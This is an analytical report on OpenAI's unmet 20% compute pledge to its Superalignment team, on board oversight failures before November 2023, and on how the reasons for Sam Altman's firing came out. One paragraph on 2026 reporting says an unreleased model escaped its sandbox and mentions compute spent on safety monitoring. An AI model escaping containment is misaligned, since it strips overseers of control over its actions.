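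Altman first replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "rigorous testing" and "world-class security". Neither reply addressed the 20% pledge. Kahn took the longer statement to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models already in development than on theoretical work to make later, more powerful ones safe, which was close to the opposite of the Superalignment team's purpose.

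By then the team no longer existed. Early reports had suggested that John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, would take it over. But on 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI confirmed this to CNN, saying that it had begun the process "in recent weeks" and that spreading the members across its research groups would help it achieve the team's goals.

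Once OpenAI dissolved the team, it could no longer keep a promise to give that team the compute, even if it had planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027. The team was gone more than two years before that year began. OpenAI could keep the pledge only if the compute was promised for work on the problem, whoever did it, and researchers elsewhere in the company used the chips. Only OpenAI could show whether they did, and it has published no figures.

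### OpenAI widens the pledge

In a letter to Altman dated 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked the company to describe the steps it was taking if so, or to say what percentage safety research was getting if not.

OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which let it avoid giving a percentage. It described the pledge as "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" for AI safety over "a multi-year period". It added that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not just one team. Altman made the same point in a post on 1 August, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024), but he left out the words "had secured",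 so his version sounded like a share of all OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI was right that the 2023 pledge was not only for one team, since it had written then that many teams would contribute. But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. OpenAI had said in 2023 that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. If the 20% covers all of those efforts, the company can count work it was already doing. OpenAI had also replaced the four-year limit with "a multi-year period", which has no clear end.

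By the summer of 2026, reporting on OpenAI's safety work included a different 20% figure. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The next day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company's new monitoring used about 20 units of computing power for every 100 units of monitored work. This monitoring might count towards the pledge as Altman restated it in 2024, but it has little to do with the 2023 pledge, which was for research into an unsolved problem.

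### The estimate of 1 to 2%

For almost two years, public evidence indicated that the team had received far less than 20%, but not how much less. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman in which four people put the team's share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute, much of it on OpenAI's oldest chips. Older chips do less work, so a count of chips would overstate the team's share. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of the investigation, also gives the 1 to 2% figure.

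Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been an effective retention tool. Researchers who work on large models need many chips, so a promise of a fifth of the company's supply is a good reason to stay. It was probably also a good reason to join, since OpenAI had used the announcement to recruit. Such a promise can attract and retain researchers for as long as they believe it, whether or not they get the chips.

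When the shortfall came up, Murati reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic. If she did, that supports the one Fortune source who traced the problem back to the beginning. It would also mean a senior executive had thought OpenAI could not keep a promise it was still advertising. OpenAI disputed the magazine's account.

The estimate fits what Fortune had reported, but some of The New Yorker's four sources may also have been among Fortune's six, so the two reports may not represent ten separate witnesses. How the 1 to 2% compares with the pledge also depends on the total used. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by the spring of 2024, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the July 2023 stock, close to the reading of the pledge as 5% a year. Fortune's sources measured the team's share against the July 2023 stock and still found it far below 20%.

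No internal record of the team's allocation has been published, and none is known to be among the trial exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit. To determine whether OpenAI kept the pledge, outsiders would need to see the team's quarterly budgets, its rejected requests and an inventory of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They would also need to know how much compute other teams spent on superintelligence alignment, because OpenAI could count that toward the 20%.

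Rosie Campbell, who had worked on an OpenAI team preparing for advanced AI, testified at the trial that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered her testimony, reported no figure for the Superalignment team's compute. It also reported that she learned only at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband that team, but OpenAI had confirmed this in May of that year. She or the reporter may have confused two events.

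| Date | The 20% pledge |
|---|---|
| Start of the conduct | Between July and late November 2023: OpenAI starts refusing the team's requests |
| First insiders' knowledge | The same period: team members learn of the refusals |
| First public hint | 17 May 2024: Leike's posts |
| First public report | 17 May 2024 (TechCrunch, on the refusals) or 21 May 2024 (Fortune, on the missed pledge) |
| Confirmation | None |
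| Remedy | None: OpenAI maintains that it is keeping the pledge |

The disclosure lag was therefore between about 6 and 10.5 months, depending mostly on which of Fortune's sources was right about when it began. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI broke the promise only when it began to dissolve the team, and the lag was a few weeks. The confirmation lag has not ended, and by December 2026 it had lasted at least three years, or less if counted from the team's dissolution.

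## What OpenAI's directors were not told before November 2023

OpenAI's outside directors had the power to replace the chief executive, but several times they learned what the company was doing only by accident. The Superalignment researchers, by contrast, knew they were not getting their chips. At the end of 2022, three of the board's nine members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

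When the board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, it told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who had joined the board in 2021, gave the first detailed examples on The TED AI Show, a podcast, on 28 May 2024. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, added more in March 2025 in an extract from her biography of Altman, which Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) summarises. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 added further details, and in May 2026 jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit heard sworn testimony from several former directors. These accounts largely agree, but they probably share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

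### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the outside directors beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on the podcast (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner had come across screenshots and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things".

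Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Toner has no such known ties to Musk.

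There is a reasonable case that the board didn't need to know about ChatGPT's release in advance. Staff thought of it as a low-key research preview, and OpenAI's announcement described only a model that "interacts in a conversational way", according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. Boards do not usually approve every product, and few people at the company expected ChatGPT to become a sensation.

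How far this excuses the omission depends on what else executives told the directors. The omission is odd if they routinely briefed the board on releases of a similar size, but much less so if the board met rarely and dealt mainly with money and strategy. The board's agendas could settle the matter, but they are not public. Toner took the episode as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". That is a lot to conclude from one product launch, and although ChatGPT is the most famous of the directors' examples, it is probably the weakest.

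### Who owned the Startup Fund

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund in May 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Altman personally owned the fund, despite its name. It was worth $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's extract.

The directors learned about the fund in stages. In summer 2023 one of them overheard someone mention it at a dinner party, according to TBPN Digest (2025). The first worry was that the fund's money was not going to the investors who should have received it. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* describes "months of obfuscation" before the board learned that Altman owned the fund. By then OpenAI had been promoting it for more than two years.

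Altman said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #12*. That may be true, and legal ownership does not in itself show that he made money from the fund. But Toner complained that Altman had been telling the board he had no financial interest in the company, Fortune (2024) reported. A stake could have barred him from some votes, so the other directors needed to know about anything that might count as one. The arrangement lasted two years, so Altman had many chances to tell them about it.

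Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. He gave up control of it that spring, shortly before Helen Toner, a former director, said the board had not known he owned it. Altman has acknowledged the ownership, but the claim that he did not tell the board comes mostly from the directors themselves.

### GPT-4 features without approval

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. Microsoft dates the panel's procedures to 2021 and describes capability thresholds that trigger a review. Despite its name, the panel was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, who could learn of its decisions only if someone told them.

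At a December 2022 meeting, Altman assured the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" features of the then unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one. The New Yorker described the two unapproved features as the most controversial. One let users fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further for a particular task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

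Toner's request worked because the panel's approvals were recorded. If she had asked Altman whether he was sure, he could have repeated himself. The documents let her check each of the three features without relying on his memory or honesty. She did not need to understand the technology, but she did need to know that the panel existed and that its approvals were documented. Nobody else who heard the assurance is known to have checked it.

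Altman may have made an honest mistake. Someone could have told him that the approvals were complete when two were still pending, or he could have mixed up the three items in a long meeting. But the error made OpenAI look more careful than it was, and it concerned the features that most needed a review. Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", which would be harder to explain as a single mistake. The documents she received are not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly what Altman got wrong.

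OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the directors probably had some time to act on what Toner had found. McCauley, another outside director, emailed her colleagues that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny". Toner's remark in May 2024 was too general to reveal what had happened, and the public first learned of the three features from Hagey's extract ten months later.

### The unreviewed release in India

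Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been on the board since 2018. As she left the December 2022 meeting, an employee asked her whether she had heard about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released a version of Bing there with an early form of GPT-4, without the required review by the Deployment Safety Board. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it in the briefing of about six hours that the directors had just attended, according to TBPN Digest. The directors might not have learned of it if the employee had assumed that McCauley already knew.

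It is less clear what Altman knew that day. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of The New Yorker's findings, states that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not learn of the release at the time. Both can be true if Microsoft heard the advice and went ahead without telling OpenAI's leadership. In that case, thezvi goes too far in writing that Altman "allowed" the launch. Still, users in India were complaining about the chatbot on a Microsoft forum by late November, according to Futurism, and at least one OpenAI employee was already calling the episode a breach. It would be surprising if Altman had heard nothing.

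The public got its first hint in February 2023, soon after Bing's chatbot became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Readers could have inferred that Microsoft had missed some warning signs, but not that it had skipped a safety review.

On 4 June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing that Microsoft was testing in India contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety panel's approval before the tests, and that the panel did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of them through reports that Bing was behaving strangely. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, which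 made his account easier to dismiss.

Microsoft's explanation changed over time:

- **February 2023.** A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".
- **June 2024.** Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied Kokotajlo's account. He said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, he said, after "a predecessor to the safety board" approved it.
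- **By April 2026.** Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam.

The first statement may have been accurate but incomplete, since Microsoft could have tested older models in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2022. If the third statement is right, the second was wrong on the central point, though Shaw may not have known that. Platformer observed that the India release was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it. Because of the denial, a reader who trusted the company could reasonably have concluded that the former employees had very little evidence for their complaints.

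Shaw's reference to a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account that the joint panel's procedures date from 2021. The panel may only have changed its name. Under either name, a review process existed in 2022, and Microsoft should have used it before giving GPT-4 to the public in India.

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed only which model it had tested, and did so after The New Yorker's investigation. Madhyamam does not quote the confirmation, so Microsoft may have conceded the point earlier. The claim that the review was missing rests on the accounts of OpenAI's staff and directors. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

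### GPT-4 Turbo and the chip venture

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo. According to The New Yorker, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model did not need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer. Murati checked with Kwon on Slack, and he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The outside directors learned of this in autumn 2023 from memos Sutskever sent them, and the public learned of it in March 2025 from Hagey's extract.

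This assurance went to an executive, whereas the one about GPT-4 went to the board. The evidence for it is also better, because Kwon answered in writing. His answer shows that he did not think he had given the advice, but not what Altman had heard or from whom. A lawyer's cautious answer can easily become a firm "no" when it is retold. OpenAI's representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

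Even thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, considers the decision to skip the review "not crazy" and objects mainly to the false claim about the lawyer. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was stricter, testifying at the Musk trial that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. They had also asked him to assume that their version of events was true, so his testimony bears on how serious the conduct would be but is not evidence that it happened.

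Much less is known about Altman's plan for a chip company. Within days of his firing, Bloomberg reported that he had been trying to raise tens of billions of dollars for it from Middle Eastern investors. Such a company would have concerned the directors because OpenAI would have been an obvious customer, and Altman could have ended up on both sides of the deal. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss his entanglements in the Gulf as a national security concern. No known public testimony or document establishes what he told the directors about the chip venture, or when. They may have known about it, so it should not count as an omission until better evidence appears.

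### One delay for directors and another for the public

| Item | Start | Outside directors learn | Public learns | Directors' delay | Public's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launched without notice to the board | 30 November 2022 | At or soon after the launch | 28 May 2024 | Probably hours or days | 18 months |
| Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund | May 2021, if he owned it from the announcement | By autumn 2023 | February 2024 | More than 2 years | About 2 years 9 months |
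| False assurance about GPT-4 features | December 2022 | After Toner's request, exact date unknown | March 2025 | Probably days or weeks | About 2 years 3 months |
| India release without review | November 2022 or earlier | December 2022 | 4 June 2024 | Weeks, perhaps longer | At least 18 months |
| Claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no approval | 2023 | Autumn 2023 | March 2025 | Less than a year | About 1.5 to 2 years |
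| Chip venture | Unknown | Unknown | November 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

For the fund and the India release, the table shows when the public learned the underlying fact. It took about three more months for the public to learn that the board had not known about the fund, and almost ten more months to learn how McCauley had found out about the India release. Measured to those later dates, the lags would be about three years for the fund and at least two years and three months for the India release.

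The Startup Fund was hidden from directors for most of the time it was hidden from the public. In the other cases with known dates, directors found out fairly quickly, and most of the delay before the public found out came after that. Toner and McCauley probably knew about ChatGPT, the missing approvals and India by early 2023. They did not tell the public, which is usual because directors are expected to keep a company's business confidential and deal with problems privately.

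The board took until November 2023 to deal with these incidents privately. Toner says Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", so no single incident seemed to justify firing him. The board was also in a weak position to act. It spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to appoint, according to TBPN Digest, and three of its nine members left during 2023. Meanwhile, Microsoft, which knew at least about its own test in India, invested another $10 billion, and OpenAI released GPT-4 to customers who didn't know about the missing approvals.

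The directors learned of these matters from a social media post, a dinner party, a question in a hallway and a colleague's memos. The false assurance about GPT-4 was the only one that came out because a director went looking. There may well be other things the directors were not told and never happened to hear about.

The jury did not hear Toner's sworn testimony about ChatGPT until almost three and a half years after the launch. Techyes (2026) reported, however, that the court had unsealed parts of the depositions of Toner, McCauley, Murati and Altman before the trial.

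### The replies from Altman and OpenAI

Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the firing, responded to the podcast in a May 2024 statement, writing, "We are disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues." The statement did not dispute any of her examples. OpenAI had by then commissioned an outside review of the firing and may have felt that the matter was closed. The company did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment on her remarks.

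Altman said under oath on 12 May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

A misunderstanding could explain what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, and perhaps the assurance about the three features. It does not explain the Startup Fund or the India release well, because the complaint there is that he said nothing. His silence does not prove that he meant to deceive the board. He denies any such intent, and a chief executive who sees the board as a formality may not think to tell it things. But McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, and a board with such doubts cannot do its job, whatever his motives were.

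Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman and then lost their seats, so they have a strong motive to present the decision as justified. Sutskever's account is harder to dismiss as self-serving. He came to regret the firing and put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, yet he testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not settle whose account was right, because it was based on the deadline for suing. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

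## How the reasons for Sam Altman's firing came out

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in a video meeting on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. Its reasons took about two and a half years to come out. The directors already knew about the ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund and the missing safety reviews when they voted, but the public learned of them gradually, from former directors, journalists and eventually court records.

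### Five days in November

By that autumn six directors were left. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, did not. Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit, he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board reached that point after a series of directors left in 2023.

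Sutskever took his concerns to Toner. He then talked to all three outside directors, who asked for screenshots to support his claims. He sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wanted the directors to fire Altman.

The four directors fired Altman. In the announcement, they wrote only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reported from the trial.

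Over the weekend, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees. The remaining directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. The directors then hired Emmett Shear to replace Murati. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned.

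Sutskever signed it too. In testimony quoted by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, he said he had come to think that OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman stayed out. Altman returned as chief executive. Of the directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

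### Why the directors said so little

The directors kept their explanation short on legal advice. A board that publicly calls its former chief executive a liar risks a defamation suit and may have to prove every detail it gives. Saying little is sensible after an ordinary dismissal, when the board still has a company to run. But OpenAI's directors had a few days to win over employees who could all leave, and the legal advice left the board with almost nothing to tell them.

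The directors were also protecting a source, Murati, whom they had just put in charge. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, and according to Keach Hagey's 2025 extract, the directors felt unable to reveal her part in it. In one section of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him critical feedback. The directors could not show the staff their best documents without exposing her.

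Sutskever didn't send the memo to Altman or Brockman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. When a lawyer asked what harm a leak would have done, he could offer only "a generalized concern". A disappearing email is harder to leak, but it can also leave its recipients with nothing to quote later.

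Copies of the memo survived, and two years later Musk's lawyers showed it to Sutskever as an exhibit. They did not have a second memo, about Brockman, which Sutskever had also sent to the directors. When they complained, Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. Musk's lawyers disagreed, but the exchange shows that in court discovery, lawyers mostly get only what they think to request.

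### The review and its missing report

The new board ordered an outside investigation of the firing. Taylor announced on 8 December 2023 that he and Summers had interviewed "several leading law firms" and chosen WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. The firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published only a short summary of WilmerHale's findings, on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had found that the old board acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a loss of trust, but Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what caused that loss. In the summary, the board also expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board, and three new outside directors were added.

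In the summary, OpenAI also said the firing did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list does not cover the old directors' main complaint, which was that Altman had misled the directors themselves. Three of their examples concerned safety reviews, but they could have objected to false or missing information about the reviews without thinking the products were dangerous.

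WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" his removal doesn't establish whether it found that he lied to the board. A law firm can conclude that an executive misled the directors and still let them decide whether to keep him.

Around the time the review ended, a leak revealed more about Murati's and Sutskever's part in the firing. *An OA update*, a forum comment written in response, interpreted the leak as a sign that Altman's opponents had lost. It predicted that the review would clear him because its scope had been narrow from the start. The review did clear him, but the claim about its scope can't be checked without the instructions WilmerHale received, which OpenAI has not published.

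The New Yorker revealed in April 2026 that there was no full written report, because WilmerHale had given its findings orally. For two years, anyone reading the summary could assume that OpenAI had one. Taylor defended the decision by saying that a written report had not been needed.

Taylor has a point as far as he and Summers are concerned, because they oversaw the review and could question the lawyers directly. Companies that expect lawsuits also often avoid creating a document that the other side could demand. But a director who joined later, or a regulator, would have had to rely on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers remembered. An oral report also leaves much less for a court to unseal, and the courts turned out to be the main source of detail about the firing.

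The lack of a written report matters more because people had doubts about Taylor's independence. McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board and she worried Taylor would be partial to him. She recalled that Taylor himself may have brought up his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat, which would be to Taylor's credit. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, but was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

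### From the former directors' article to the witness stand

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist on 26 May 2024 that senior leaders at OpenAI had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They did not name the leaders. Toner's podcast interview followed two days later. Taylor and Summers wrote in reply to the article that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, but they did not address the former directors' complaint about his honesty.

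In 2025 two journalists added names and scenes to the public account. Hagey's extract, published in March, described the memos and the roles of Sutskever and Murati. In May The Atlantic ran an extract from Karen Hao's book, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. In that account, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Hagey and Hao knew far more than earlier reporters, but readers had to trust the memories of the journalists' sources.

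Sutskever's deposition, which became public about a month after he gave it, made it possible to check a little of Hagey's reporting. Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey, who relied on other sources. He confirmed Hagey's report that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to change. But he corrected Hagey's claim that he had expected employees to cheer when Altman was fired, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

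The deposition contained the first sworn account of the memo, but it did not amount to a list of the board's reasons. That came in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, a release that Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, dates to the week before 16 January. In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer put six incidents to her one by one and she agreed that each had been a factor:

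- the deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- the launch of ChatGPT without notice
- the assurance that a safety panel had approved three GPT-4 features
- the unreviewed release in India
- the claim that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review
- a claim by Altman that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board

This is the closest thing to the explanation employees had asked for 26 months earlier. The wording is the lawyer's, and the list may be incomplete. It leaves out the Startup Fund, which Toner described in her own deposition as a reason for concern.

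The last item refers to a quarrel from October 2023, when Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and at one point he told Altman he would support her leaving the board. McCauley could judge this item because she knew what she had said about Toner, but she needed someone else to tell her what Altman had claimed.

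Toner also testified about Altman's attempts to influence who sat on the board. In April 2023 he suggested that D'Angelo leave over a conflict of interest, because Quora sold access to several companies' AI models. Toner testified that the directors had already agreed that only companies training competing models would pose a conflict, and Quora did not train any. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had become more active in overseeing the company. Altman also proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return to the board, but dropped the idea when three directors objected. The worry about D'Angelo may have been sincere, but the donation is harder to defend because it would have left a supposedly independent director indebted to the chief executive.

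The New Yorker published its investigation on 6 April 2026. It ran to 16,000 words, according to Klonick and colleagues, and drew on the memos and on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. The investigation described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", in a passage quoted by Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Apart from the missing WilmerHale report, its main contribution was to show how much of the case against Altman came from his own senior colleagues.

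Jurors heard many of the same people a month later. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner, in video testimony, described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the phrase "toxic culture of lying" came up again in a former director's recorded testimony. The phrase probably goes back to the same conversations with senior leaders that Toner and McCauley had written about in 2024, so it should not count as fresh evidence. The trial added few new facts about the firing, but witnesses had to stand by their accounts under oath, and Altman had to answer them.

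### How strong the memos' evidence was

Sutskever testified that the memo about Altman was 52 pages long. The New Yorker described about 70 pages of memos, a total that probably includes the memo about Brockman, which would then be about 18 pages long.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the Altman memo with Sutskever and asked where he had got each claim.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Whether he checked it |
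|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | He was directly involved |
| Altman misreported a lawyer's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed safety review | Screenshots from Murati | He did not ask Jason Kwon, the lawyer |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, against each other | Murati | No check mentioned |
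| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Material from Murati | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between the two |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive | He did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |

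Sutskever answered "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to the people he named. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to several people, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether they had. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

The claims about Y Combinator and Stripe are almost worthless as evidence. They describe events at other companies, the Y Combinator claim reached Sutskever third-hand at best, and one conversation with Lightcap or Brockman might have settled whether to include them. The screenshots are much better evidence because they show what people wrote. But whoever chose them also decided what to leave out, and if Murati had misunderstood Altman or resented him, that could have affected many of the memo's examples.

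Sutskever now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", but he did not withdraw his conclusion. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view on the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no, and at the trial he again confirmed what he had written about Altman. He said this even though he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

Sutskever's court testimony was less clear about how he had assembled the evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected it for about a year. In his deposition, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but collected the supporting screenshots only when the directors asked for them. The deposition account is more detailed and fits better with how heavily he relied on Murati, because a year of his own collecting should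 have turned up more material from other people.

In a recording that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Murati described "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that Altman had been deceptive with her at times and had undermined her as technology chief. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth when he claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety panel, and she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her testimony is first-hand evidence for an accusation that Sutskever could only pass on, and Kwon's written reply supports it.

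But Murati had also wanted Altman to stay. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) argues that her records "mostly confuse her own story". It does look odd that she gave the directors evidence of Altman's dishonesty and then pressed them to justify firing him. The simplest explanation is that she thought Altman was a bad manager but that removing him suddenly was worse, since by her account OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She may have hoped the directors would restrain him rather than fire him, in which case they misjudged what their main source wanted.

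Eddy also raised Toner's possible loyalties. Toner and the husband of Anthropic's president had both been associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, and Sutskever remembered Toner as the director most in favor of merging with Anthropic. This is weak evidence about why she voted to fire Altman, because the merger talks began after the vote, when OpenAI looked as if it might collapse. Sutskever also did not know which side had approached the other.

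The New Yorker found no single decisive proof in the memos. That is awkward for the directors but does not refute them, because they never claimed to have one. Many small incidents that point the same way can be convincing if they come from different people. The memo is weak by that standard. McCauley's list is stronger, because four of its six items concern events the directors had dealt with themselves, most of them long before Sutskever wrote anything. Without the memo, there would still be a reasonable case that Altman kept important things from his board. The case that he routinely lied to his executives would rest mainly on Murati and on what Sutskever and Amodei had experienced themselves.

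### Whether an earlier explanation would have kept Altman out

Hao attributes part of the collapse to "a lack of clarity from the board". Employees were shown no evidence, so they could reasonably suspect that the directors had none. If the first announcement had included the six incidents, some employees would probably have hesitated to sign the letter, and investors would have found it harder to treat the firing as a whim.

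Yet the two executives who knew the evidence against Altman best both ended up supporting his return. Murati had supplied much of it and Sutskever had written it up. They supported him because they feared the company would fall apart, not because they had decided he was honest. A fuller explanation of the firing would have eased that fear only if it had persuaded most of the staff to stay.

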